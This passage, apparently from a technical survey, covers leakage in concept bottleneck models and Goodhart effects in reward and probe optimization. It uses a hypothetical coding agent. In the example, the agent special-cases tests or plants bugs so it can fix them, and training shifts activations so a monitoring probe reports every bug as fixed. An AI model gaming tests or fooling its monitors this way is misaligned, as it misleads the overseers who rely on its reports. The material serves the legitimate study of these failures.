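Debole and colleagues measure leakage by testing whether seemingly irrelevant concepts predict the answer. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, starting with the weakest. For the first ℓ concepts on the list, they train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's activations. The gap is the difference between the two F1 scores:

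gap(ℓ) = F1 from activations − F1 from true concepts

The leakage score is the average gap over every ℓ, with negative gaps counted as zero, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. Standard concept bottleneck models scored 0.10 on the bird photographs, 0.18 on Shapes3d and 0.41 on the celebrity faces, where the task was to predict gender. Most of the leakage on the faces seemed to come from the outputs for "big lips" and "bald". The gap remained positive even with all 39 concepts, so the activations contained information about gender that the true concept values did not.

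This method is fairly simple, but its linear classifier may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The score also doesn't show where the leakage came from. On the celebrity faces, a model trained on LLaVA's labels scored 0.99, close to the maximum. Most of the models in that comparison learned their concepts before the task, so the task loss may have contributed little to that score. A head that copied LLaVA's labels would also score highly if LLaVA was more likely to report certain features for men than for women.

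Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a more direct definition. They ask how much the activations reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

The leakage is estimated with a decision tree trained on true concept values. The tree sorts the examples into groups, and each group is then tested to see whether a concept probability can split it further. In the coding example, the tree would put all the changes that fix the bug into one group, half of them merged. Splitting that group at an activation of 0.995 separates the merged changes from the rest and removes one bit of uncertainty per change. Every new split must meet the original tree's minimum group size, so that it reflects new information and not a looser rule. This method shows which cases the leakage affects, but it finds only information that a tree can use.

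Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same quantity with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the activations. Both classifiers must produce well-calibrated probabilities, because the estimate is the difference between their average losses. If the second classifier trains badly, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. This happened in some experiments, most often with random forests. XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, was the most reliable. They tested the measure only on artificial data, and in most of those tests they generated the "predicted" concepts by formula instead of training a model.

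Parisini and colleagues compare each activation with its concept separately. Their score for task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, ( I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) ) / H(Y) )

They estimate the mutual information from the distances between neighboring data points. This requires no extra classifier, but the estimates become biased when a concept is represented by a vector of many numbers.

The score can miss an output that tracks the wrong property. The table applies both definitions to three possible versions of the company's "the bug is fixed" output.

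| What the activation reveals | Concept accuracy | CTL | I(Y; Ĉ given C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the bug is fixed | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the bug is fixed and, for repairs, whether the change is small | 100% | 0.62 | 0.50 bits |
| Only whether the change is small | 50% | 0 | 0.50 bits |

An output that reveals only the size of the change is unrelated to the bug, but its CTL is zero because size and repair are equally informative about the merge decision. Conditional mutual information and concept accuracy both detect the problem. CTL also examines activations one at a time, so it can miss information that several activations carry only in combination.

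For inter-concept leakage, Parisini and colleagues use

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)) )

This compares two activations with each other, whereas the definition above compares an activation with another concept's true value, so the results can differ. For example, if the outputs "the bug is fixed" and "the change has comments" both contain the size of the change, their ICL rises even if neither contains information about the other's concept.

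Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against interventions by replacing every activation with its true value and measuring how far accuracy fell below that of a task head trained on true values from the start. In one comparison, two models had perfect concept and task accuracy, but the shortfall was zero for the model with λ = 0.1 and 67 percentage points for the one with λ = 0.01. The second model's task head had evidently learned to depend on something other than the concepts. Across eight settings, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The check is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, a model can leak and still respond well to interventions.

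They also criticize an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, which trains a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's activation. The score was well above zero for models that should have had no leakage, and it varied considerably when they repeated the measurement. Almudévar and colleagues had better results with it, finding a rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.90 with their own measure of missing properties across model types. The oracle impurity score may be accurate enough to distinguish very different designs but too noisy to compare similar models.

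All of these measures need the true concept values, but in practice researchers use the recorded labels, which can make a truthful output look leaky. In the earlier example of predicting whether users will report a bug again, an output that tracks the real state of the bug contains 0.41 bits more information about those reports than the reviewers' marks do. Someone who treated the marks as the true concept would count this difference as leakage, even though it comes from the output correctly identifying the bug's state in cases the reviewers marked wrongly.

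### What increases or reduces leakage

Raising the concept weight usually reduces leakage. Parisini and colleagues found this both in models that pass on probabilities and in models that pass on raw scores, and Makonnen and colleagues saw the same trend in a preliminary experiment with trained models. But leakage leveled off above zero, at a minimum that depended on the type of model, as the falling penalty for a hidden signal would suggest. The minimum was higher for raw scores, as expected, because small differences between probabilities near 1 become much larger differences in raw scores.

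Developers can't assume that the highest weight is the safest, because very high weights caused other problems. On one artificial dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90% task accuracy at each of the weights 10, 20 and 50. In some models trained on pictures of simple shapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues attribute such failures to too much emphasis on the concepts at the expense of the task.

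Leakage is more useful to a model when its concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three concept weights, and leakage was higher in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the bird photographs, they kept 22 of the 112 concepts, which reduced the accuracy of a task head trained on true concept values from 100% to 84%. At a low concept weight, however, full models trained with the 22 concepts were about as accurate as those trained with all 112, apparently because the activations made up for the missing concepts.

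Makonnen and colleagues also found generally higher leakage with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest that a smaller concept layer leaves more information uncaptured. This is weaker evidence about training because they generated the activations by formula. Adding relevant concepts reduces the need for leakage, but the random-projection results show that it also creates more room for leakage, since each additional continuous output gives the task head another measurement of the backbone.

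The task head's capacity has a similarly mixed effect. A head that can only add up weighted activations can't represent a rule such as "merge if exactly one of these two properties is present". Joint training can compensate by making one concept's activation depend on the other concept, which is inter-concept leakage. When Parisini and colleagues gave models with linear task heads a more complicated task, leakage rose in seven of nine combinations, and a high concept weight generally didn't prevent it. Their result for one of the three tasks is puzzling, because the rule as printed amounts to "the third concept and at least one of the other two". A linear head can represent that rule exactly, yet they report that one trained on the true concepts reached only 69% accuracy.

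A more flexible task head removes this reason to distort the activations, but it is also better at extracting any extra information they already contain, as in the reconstruction argument.

Leakage can be especially hard to notice in models that give each concept a vector, because the vectors determine the answer but people see only the probabilities computed from them. Almudévar and colleagues tested concept embedding models, the best-known design of this type, and found that they retained more information about the missing properties than an ordinary network did on MPI3D and CIFAR-10. Parisini and colleagues found that raising the concept weight reduced the leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the information that the vectors contained about other concepts.

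## Removing the extra information or keeping it separate

The model of merge decisions leaks because the company has no concept for the size of a change. Adding the concept "the change is small" would remove the incentive to leak, but developers often don't know which concepts are missing or can't get labels for them. In that case, they can block the extra information and lose accuracy, or keep it in a separate part of the model.

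### Incomplete concept lists

A concept list is incomplete if the input contains information about the answer that the true concept values lack, so that I(Y; X | C) is above zero. A task head that receives only the true values can do no better than give the most common answer for each combination of values, c. Its accuracy is therefore at most

Σ P(c) · max P(y | c)

where the sum runs over the combinations and the maximum over the possible answers. In the merge example this is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, because half of the changes that fix the bug are small and half are large. The company could do equally well by rejecting every change.

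Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in task accuracy by shortening two complete concept lists, one for 200 bird species and one for 50 kinds of animal. The table gives task accuracy. The model in the third row has 20 unnamed outputs in addition to its concepts.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
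|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear task head given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Predicted concepts, rounded to yes or no | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Predicted concepts plus unnamed outputs | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With complete concept lists, a model that uses rounded concepts is almost as accurate as an ordinary network. With only nine animal concepts, it is 24 percentage points less accurate, and even perfect concept predictions would recover only a third of that loss. On birds, shortening the list lowered accuracy by 22 points when the task head used rounded predictions, but by only 15 when it used the true concepts. The 7-point difference is probably due to the loss of overlapping concepts, which help a task head compensate when one of them is wrong.

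Independent training, which trains the task head on the concept labels, stops the head from learning a code in the activations, but it similarly reduces task performance. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 bird species with the smaller of two pretrained networks. The independently trained model reached 66.2%, compared with 91.3% for a network without a concept layer.

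### Rounding without losing uncertainty

Rounding each concept output to yes or no removes the extra information in its decimals. Lockhart and colleagues demonstrated this on points in a plane that form four clusters. The concept separates the upper clusters from the lower ones and is unrelated to the answer, so a task head that predicts the answer from the concept should do no better than chance. With unrounded probabilities, its accuracy was 86%. The probability depends on a point's distance from the line between the two groups, and the clusters lie at different distances, so the probability also indicates which cluster the point belongs to. Rounding reduced the accuracy to 50%.

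But rounding also discards the concept head's genuine uncertainty, which can be useful. In another of their datasets, every example with one of the two answers had a concept that was impossible to determine. A task head could do well by choosing that answer whenever the concept head's output was uncertain, but with rounded concept outputs its accuracy was only 52%.

Their remedy is to switch off a random selection of the network's units, predict the concept, round the result, and repeat this many times. If 60 of 100 runs give "present", the task head receives 0.6. This raised accuracy on the second dataset to 95% and left it at chance on the first. Averaging the probabilities without rounding them first brought the leak back, and accuracy on the first dataset was 84%.

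In these experiments, the task head was a fixed rule that copied the answer of the nearest examples, so it could not influence the concept head. But the share of "present" runs is still a fractional value, and joint training could presumably lead the concept head to encode a signal in that share.

### Penalizing information about the answer

A developer who wants joint training can add a leakage penalty to the loss. Moreau and colleagues did this with a model that sorted news articles with photographs into sports, music, food and technology. A language model proposed 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance", and the concept labels were similarity scores from two other models. For each concept, they penalized the square of the task leakage score CTL, without its floor at zero, so the penalty also applies when an activation contains less information about the class than the label does.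 They estimated the information by smoothing the distribution of each activation within each class, which makes the penalty differentiable. The penalty started at zero and grew during training so that the concept head could learn the concepts first.

Early in training, the activation for "athletic performance" was highest for sports, as it should be, but it also separated food, music and technology articles from each other. By the end, the distributions for those three classes had nearly merged. The penalty reduced measured leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, and slightly reduced concept error, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%.

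Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear task head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept-class pair and adds up the results. This halved the concept error and reduced leakage by 30%, which is consistent with the idea that when the task head is too simple, training makes the concept outputs compensate.

The news task is easy, however, and 195 concepts may be enough to separate four classes almost completely, so blocking leakage should reduce accuracy only slightly there. On the 15 bird species, the full method reached 79.3%, better than independent training but 12 points below the network without concepts. Moreau and colleagues write that their method has the least leakage on every dataset and network, but in their results for the larger network on birds, it leaked 0.045, compared with 0.025 for independent training.

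The penalty also treats the concept label as the truth. When the company predicts whether users will report a bug again, the penalty therefore counts a truthful output's extra 0.41 bits of information as leakage. Dividing 0.41 by the entropy of the reports, 0.97 bits, and squaring the result gives the truthful output a penalty of about 0.18, while an output that copied the marks would have a penalty of zero.

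### Allowing leakage only where concepts run out

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also use their tree-based measure of leakage to limit the leakage. One decision tree uses only yes-or-no concepts, and a second may use the concept head's probabilities only within groups that the first can't divide further.

In one case, the tree could not separate red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones using its concepts. The second tree separated them by the probability of "solid breast pattern", which was below 70% for the red-bellied birds. The method calibrates the probabilities first, so a concept with a probability of 70% is present about 70% of the time. A person can then read the rule as "the model is not confident that the breast is solid". That accurately describes the model's confidence, but it helps identify the species only because the concept head happens to be less certain about one bird than the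 other.

The restriction gives up most of the benefit of leakage. On a bird dataset with 45 concepts, the yes-or-no tree reached 46.5% accuracy, the mixed version 47.4%, a tree free to use probabilities everywhere 55.6%, and an ordinary network 84.4%. The mixed version does better when the concept head is trained jointly, but its probabilities then no longer reflect confidence, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo leave them uncalibrated. On handwritten digits described by shape, a jointly trained mixed version with a low concept weight reached 83.2%, against 47.2% for the yes-or-no tree, but its concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. The merged trees also become hard to read on large datasets.

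### An unnamed side channel

A side channel is a set of extra outputs, z, that have no names or concept labels. The task head computes f(ĉ, z) instead of f(ĉ). In the merge example, z could carry the size of the change, so the output for "the bug is fixed" would no longer need to. That output could be 0.999 for every real repair, so it would be true and the merge decision would be right. But a person who read only the named output wouldn't learn why the company rejected a large repair.

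A side channel can take over the whole task. To detect this, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often the final answer stays the same when they replace z with a value that doesn't depend on the input, for instance by averaging over its values in the training data. In the merge example, the score would be 75%. Without the size, the model must treat all repairs alike, so its decision flips for half of them, which are a quarter of all changes. The score is estimated from test examples. By their formula, 1,000 examples determine it to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, though they state 2.

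Debot and Marra can also add a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the model's answers with and without the side channel. A strong enough penalty limits the model to the accuracy that the concepts alone allow. They found that existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. This can happen even with a complete concept list, because a linear task head may need the side channel to make up for rules it can't represent.

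Correcting a concept normally leaves the side channel as it was, even if the two are related. Marcou and colleagues model the raw scores of concepts and unnamed outputs as a joint normal distribution, so that a correction to one concept also shifts whatever varies with it. For one concept and one unnamed output, the shift is

change in z = (covariance / variance of the concept score) · change in the concept score

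With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept score by 4 raises z by 2. With 22 bird concepts, this model had a concept ROC-AUC of 97.5%, compared with 97.0% for the yes-or-no model, and its task accuracy was 20 points higher. The unnamed outputs therefore did not make the named ones worse as measured by ROC-AUC.

### The case for benign leakage

In a 2026 ICML paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. He argues that complete concept lists are rare and that few people will use a model much less accurate than an ordinary network. If the answer depends on something no concept covers, an accurate model still has to get that information to its task head. He calls leakage benign if it supplies this information without degrading the concepts or the effect of correcting them.

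His definition divides each concept's representation into a part that an intervention changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. In a model with a side channel, the first part is the named activation and the remainder is the side channel. Sufficiency requires the remainders together, R, to contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization requires each concept's own contribution to the answer to sit in the part that an intervention changes:

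I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. If the merge model had a side channel containing exactly the size of the change, both sides of the first condition would be 0.50 bits. The second condition is less exact than it looks. Its left side would be 0.50 bits and its right side 0.31, although the bug and the size are perfectly separate, because knowing the size changes how much the state of the bug matters. It is better to read it as a rough description of the aim.

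To train such models, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that results when every concept is set to its label:

L_int = average of L_task( f(c, R), y )

With cross-entropy and a flexible enough task head, the lowest value this can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so reducing the loss means putting more of the missing information into R. This establishes sufficiency, assuming that setting the concepts leaves the remainder intact. His hypothesis for localization is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the slot that already holds its label is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

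In an ordinary joint model, a concept's activation also contains the extra information, so correcting the concept by replacing its activation deletes that information. On animal data with nine concepts, joint models trained with the added loss were at first more accurate than the leak-free model, but they lost accuracy as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

### The test on 22 bird concepts

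His main example has 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed activations. He compares it with a leak-free model, trained independently with no side channel. Task accuracy was 73.3% with the side channel and 47.6% without it. The concept outputs were about equally good, with average ROC-AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9% respectively.

He then asked whether the two task heads use the concepts in similar ways. Both are linear, so for each species he listed the five activations with the largest weights. The two models' lists shared 4.31 activations on average. Lists from two leak-free models from different training runs shared 4.45, so the side channel made little difference by this measure. The list from a model with the same design but without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model's, which is still far more than the roughly 0.05 expected from picking five of the 522 activations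 at random.

This is good evidence that a large side channel doesn't have to make concept outputs less accurate, and that the added loss makes the task head use them. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answers. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so many small contributions from the side channel could outweigh the five largest. The size of a weight is also an unreliable measure of an unnamed activation's importance, because the activation has no fixed scale. If training doubles the activation and halves its weight, the answer stays the same. The score that Debot and Marra propose would test reliance on the side channel more directly.

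The accuracy figures already imply that the model with the side channel relies on it a good deal, since that model was right and the leak-free model wrong for at least 26% of the test images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations will be partial, and points out that experts' explanations often are too. He adds that a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. It seems that an incomplete list can't fully explain the correct answer but can fully explain the answer the model gives. For example, if a leak-free merge model rejects everything, its concepts fully account for its decisions, even though it is a poor model.

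The difference matters most if the side channel carries something objectionable. Suppose it contains the seniority of the person who requested the change, and the model merges whatever senior staff request. The output for "the bug is fixed" could be correct every time, and nobody reading it would notice that seniority decided the merge. Espinosa Zarlenga considers concerns about such shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside because all neural networks can learn shortcuts. However, a concept layer is partly meant to help people find them.

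The added loss also can't correct the labels it uses. In the earlier example of predicting whether users will report a bug again, suppose the model has a side channel and uses the reviewers' marks as concept labels. The concept loss still teaches the model to output "fixed" for the 100 special-cased changes. The marks leave 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the reports, and sufficiency requires the side channel to supply that missing information. The model could then correctly predict that users will report the bug again while its named output for "the bug is fixed" is 0.99, because the information that the bug remains would be in the side channel, which nobody reads.

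### What corrections reveal

Much of the case for benign leakage is that leaky models trained with the added loss improve when someone intervenes to correct their concepts. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that his two conditions, localization and sufficiency, don't guarantee this improvement. A correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

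Correcting a concept can make the final answer less accurate. Suppose the final answer is whether the bug is fixed, the concept output is wrong in 10% of cases at random, and the side channel contains a flag that is 1 exactly when the output is wrong. The task head can reverse the output whenever the flag is 1, and is then always right. If a person corrects every wrong output, the flags don't change, so the task head reverses the corrected values and accuracy drops from 100% to 90%, even though sufficiency and localization both hold.

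Setting every concept to its label during training discourages this, but people usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the added loss, correcting all 50 lowered the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction. They therefore added a second term,

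L_mono = average of max( 0, loss after one more correction − loss before it )

which reduced that share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The first added loss did have a cost, as the mean squared error of the concept outputs rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and the second brought it back only to 0.146. To avoid distorting the concepts further, Verghese and colleagues let the second term change the side channel and the task head but not the concept predictions.

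Interventions can also show that a task head largely ignores its concept outputs, even when they are accurate. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 unnamed outputs and no added loss, correcting the bird concepts barely changed task accuracy, although the concept outputs were about as accurate as those of models that responded strongly to corrections.

Conversely, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without a concept loss, but set 22 of its internal activations to the concept labels when computing the added loss. Correcting those activations then improved the network's answers. Without corrections, the activations matched the concepts with an ROC-AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.7% for the model that had learned to predict them.

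An intervention can't test the concept head's original output because it replaces that output. Once every concept has been replaced, the final answer is f(c, R), which doesn't depend on the concept head's predictions. A developer could replace the concept head with a random number generator, keep the side channel, and get the same accuracy after full correction. The improvement from correction would even look larger, because the accuracy before correction would be lower.

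These experiments also use the recorded labels as replacement values. For a special-cased change, the coding agent's concept head output and the reviewer's mark are both "fixed", so an intervention test replaces the output with the same value and corrects nothing.

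## What happens when a concept score is itself optimized

So far, training has changed the concept output to fit labels or improve the final answer. A developer can also optimize for a high concept score. For each bug, the coding company could have its agent write 50 changes and keep the one with the highest activation for "the bug is fixed". It could also reward the agent during training for writing changes that score highly. Either method can make the output less truthful even if the concept head never changes.

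### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the score is the fact plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise them. If the head gives slightly higher scores to changes with short variable names, for no good reason, the top-scoring changes will tend to have short names. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

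In the extremal variant, optimization reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Among the company's past changes, those that added more error handling may have been more likely to fix their bugs. A head that learned this pattern could give its highest score to a change that suppresses every error in the program, even though no reviewer ever saw such a change.

The causal variant arises because a repair raises the score by making the tests pass. If the company trains its agent to make the tests pass by any available means, the agent can do so without repairing the bug, and the score then carries no information about whether the bug was fixed. This is easy when the head has learned its reviewers' mistakes, because special-cased changes already score as highly as real repairs.

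In the adversarial variant, the agent's goal differs from the company's. Manheim and Garrabrant compare one form of it to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. If the company rewards its agent for every change with a high score, the agent can introduce bugs and then fix them. Each "the bug is fixed" output would be true, but the program would be no better than before.

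### The best of many candidates

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose repair is a matter of degree, because some changes remove the fault in more situations than others. Let the score be s = t + e, where t is how good the repair really is and e is the head's error. Assume t and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 standard normal values averages 1.54, so the best of 10 scores averages 1.54 · 1.41 ≈ 2.2. The expected truth behind a given score is

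E[t | s] = s · Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

which here is half the score.

| Candidates | Expected score of the best | Expected truth | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In this example, more selection always leads to better repairs, but the score overstates their quality by a growing amount. A more accurate head reduces this overstatement. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.6 and an expected true value of 2.9.

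The company could also correct for the overstatement. If it knows that half of any score is error, it can halve the score, however many candidates the agent wrote. This works as long as the relationship between score and truth stays the same for extreme scores.

### Heavy-tailed and uneven errors

The relationship changes if very large errors are more common than very good repairs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the truth is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The company keeps only changes that score above some threshold.

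| Threshold | Share of changes above it | Average truth of those changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 3% | 1.1 |
| 10 | about 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | about 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Selection improves the quality of the chosen repairs when the score threshold is moderate, but almost all the improvement disappears when the threshold is extreme. A true quality of 10 is so unlikely that nearly every score above 10 comes from a large error, and a large error is about as likely for a poor repair as for a good one.

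Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this in general for errors independent of the truth. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the truth, the average truth above the threshold returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the truth has no upper limit, the average truth rises indefinitely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and find that the tail of the error determines which applies.

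Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are expected to like them, and found mostly light tails, which makes rare, enormous errors less of a concern. But they acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of the truth, and this dependence can make selection harmful even without heavy tails.

For example, suppose the agent writes six real repairs for every special-cased change. Both kinds have an average raw score of 4, but the standard deviation is 1 for repairs and 2 for special-cased changes, because the head was trained on fewer of them. Special-cased changes make up 14% of all changes scoring above 4, 54% of those above 6 and 99% of those above 8. A company that accepted only scores above 8 to be careful would merge almost only special-cased changes.

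Converting raw scores to probabilities doesn't help here, because the conversion preserves the order of the candidates and the company would select the same changes.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the actual quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as the answers are optimized for a proxy score. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labeled the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and used the large model to measure the answers' actual quality.

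They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimized system gives the same distribution of answers as the original one and grows as the two diverge. For the best of n candidates, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that quality changed by

d(α − βd) for the best of n
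d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, quality peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and then declines while the proxy's score continues to rise. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

In the example with normal errors, truth rises roughly in proportion to d, as if β were zero. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before truth declined. More training labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimization whether the model giving the answers had 1.2 or 6 billion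 parameters.

Collecting fresh labels during optimization should delay the decline, because the new labels cover the kinds of answers that optimization has recently produced and can correct the proxy's errors on them. If a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same.

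However, these curves measure how far the proxy diverges from its labeler. If the labeler is wrong, true quality may start to fall while measured quality is still rising, and new labels from the same source won't help. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. They also warn that their curves might not apply to models that can deliberately manipulate the score, though they thought the models of 2022 could not.

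Later research has examined how the number of labels limits the useful amount of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labeled comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the second term is an upper bound on the expected maximum of that many normal values. Choosing among responses that no comparison covers can't improve the average.

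Because of the logarithm, the gain that labels can support grows very slowly as more are added. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. The theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', which seems too pessimistic for a head that learns general features. But in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the labeler and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality.

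A high score after optimization can also mean the scorer is worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each selecting from up to 405 answers. The standard model gave its selections the highest scores, but a separate reward model rated those selections lowest. If the coding company compared concept heads by how highly each one scored the changes it selected, it could easily pick the least truthful one.

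Developers often limit overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty guarantees nothing if scores have heavy tails. A model could then greatly raise its average score by giving answers with enormous scores, but so rarely that the KL divergence hardly changes. A bounded score, such as a probability, prevents this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the highest-scoring of n answers also avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of scores, because the highest score grows only slowly with n.

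### What training can change

The effect of optimization also depends on whose activations the concept head reads. Write y for a change the agent writes, h₀(y) for the original network's activations on that change, and h_θ(y) for the activations of a network whose weights θ are still training. The head computes a score s from these activations. The company can use the score in three ways:

selection: choose the candidate y with the highest s(h₀(y))
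training with a frozen copy: raise the average of s(h₀(y)) over the changes the agent writes
training on the agent's own activations: raise the average of s(h_θ(y))

Selection doesn't change the agent. Training with a frozen copy of the head changes what the agent writes, but the same code always gets the same score, so the agent can raise the score only by writing different code. That code may be a real repair or a special-cased change that the head mistakenly scores highly, so a frozen copy doesn't protect against the head's existing mistakes.

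When the head reads the agent's own activations, training can also raise the score without changing the code the agent writes. Suppose real repairs have a raw score of 4.6 and unfixed bugs have a raw score of −4.6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If training shifts the activations so that every raw score rises by 9.2, an unfixed bug scores 4.6, and the head outputs 0.99 for "the bug is fixed." Later layers can subtract the same shift, so the agent's behavior doesn't change.

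This shift doesn't affect the AUROC, because repairs still score higher than unfixed bugs. A developer who checked only the AUROC would conclude that the concept output was as good as before, although it is now high for every change. More complicated shifts could also change the order of the scores. Only training on the agent's own activations can change the representation that gives the score its meaning.

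### Using a frozen copy to reduce false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the arrangement with a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to write long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, checked claims with web searches and supplied the labels for four probes.

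The first probe finds a claim and the second estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning raises those scores. During training, these two probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic, which discourages illegible or irrelevant text that scores well with the probes.

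With the full system, including a choice among 32 candidate corrections, the hallucination rate fell by 58%. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on what it wrote next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore required the probes to keep monitoring the model. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original Gemma's hallucination rate by about 31% without further training.

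Prasad and colleagues checked for some easy ways the model could have improved its results without becoming more truthful. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become less specific. But Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final answers. If it consistently marked certain false claims as true, the probes could have learned the same errors, and the evaluation would not have shown it. Manual audits by Prasad and colleagues reduce this concern.

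The reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. Using those activations to choose among 32 corrections gave essentially the same success rates as using the frozen copy's, so there was no sign that training had made the concept harder to read. This result comes from a single training run. It also covers only the old probes, so it doesn't show whether a freshly trained probe would have done better.

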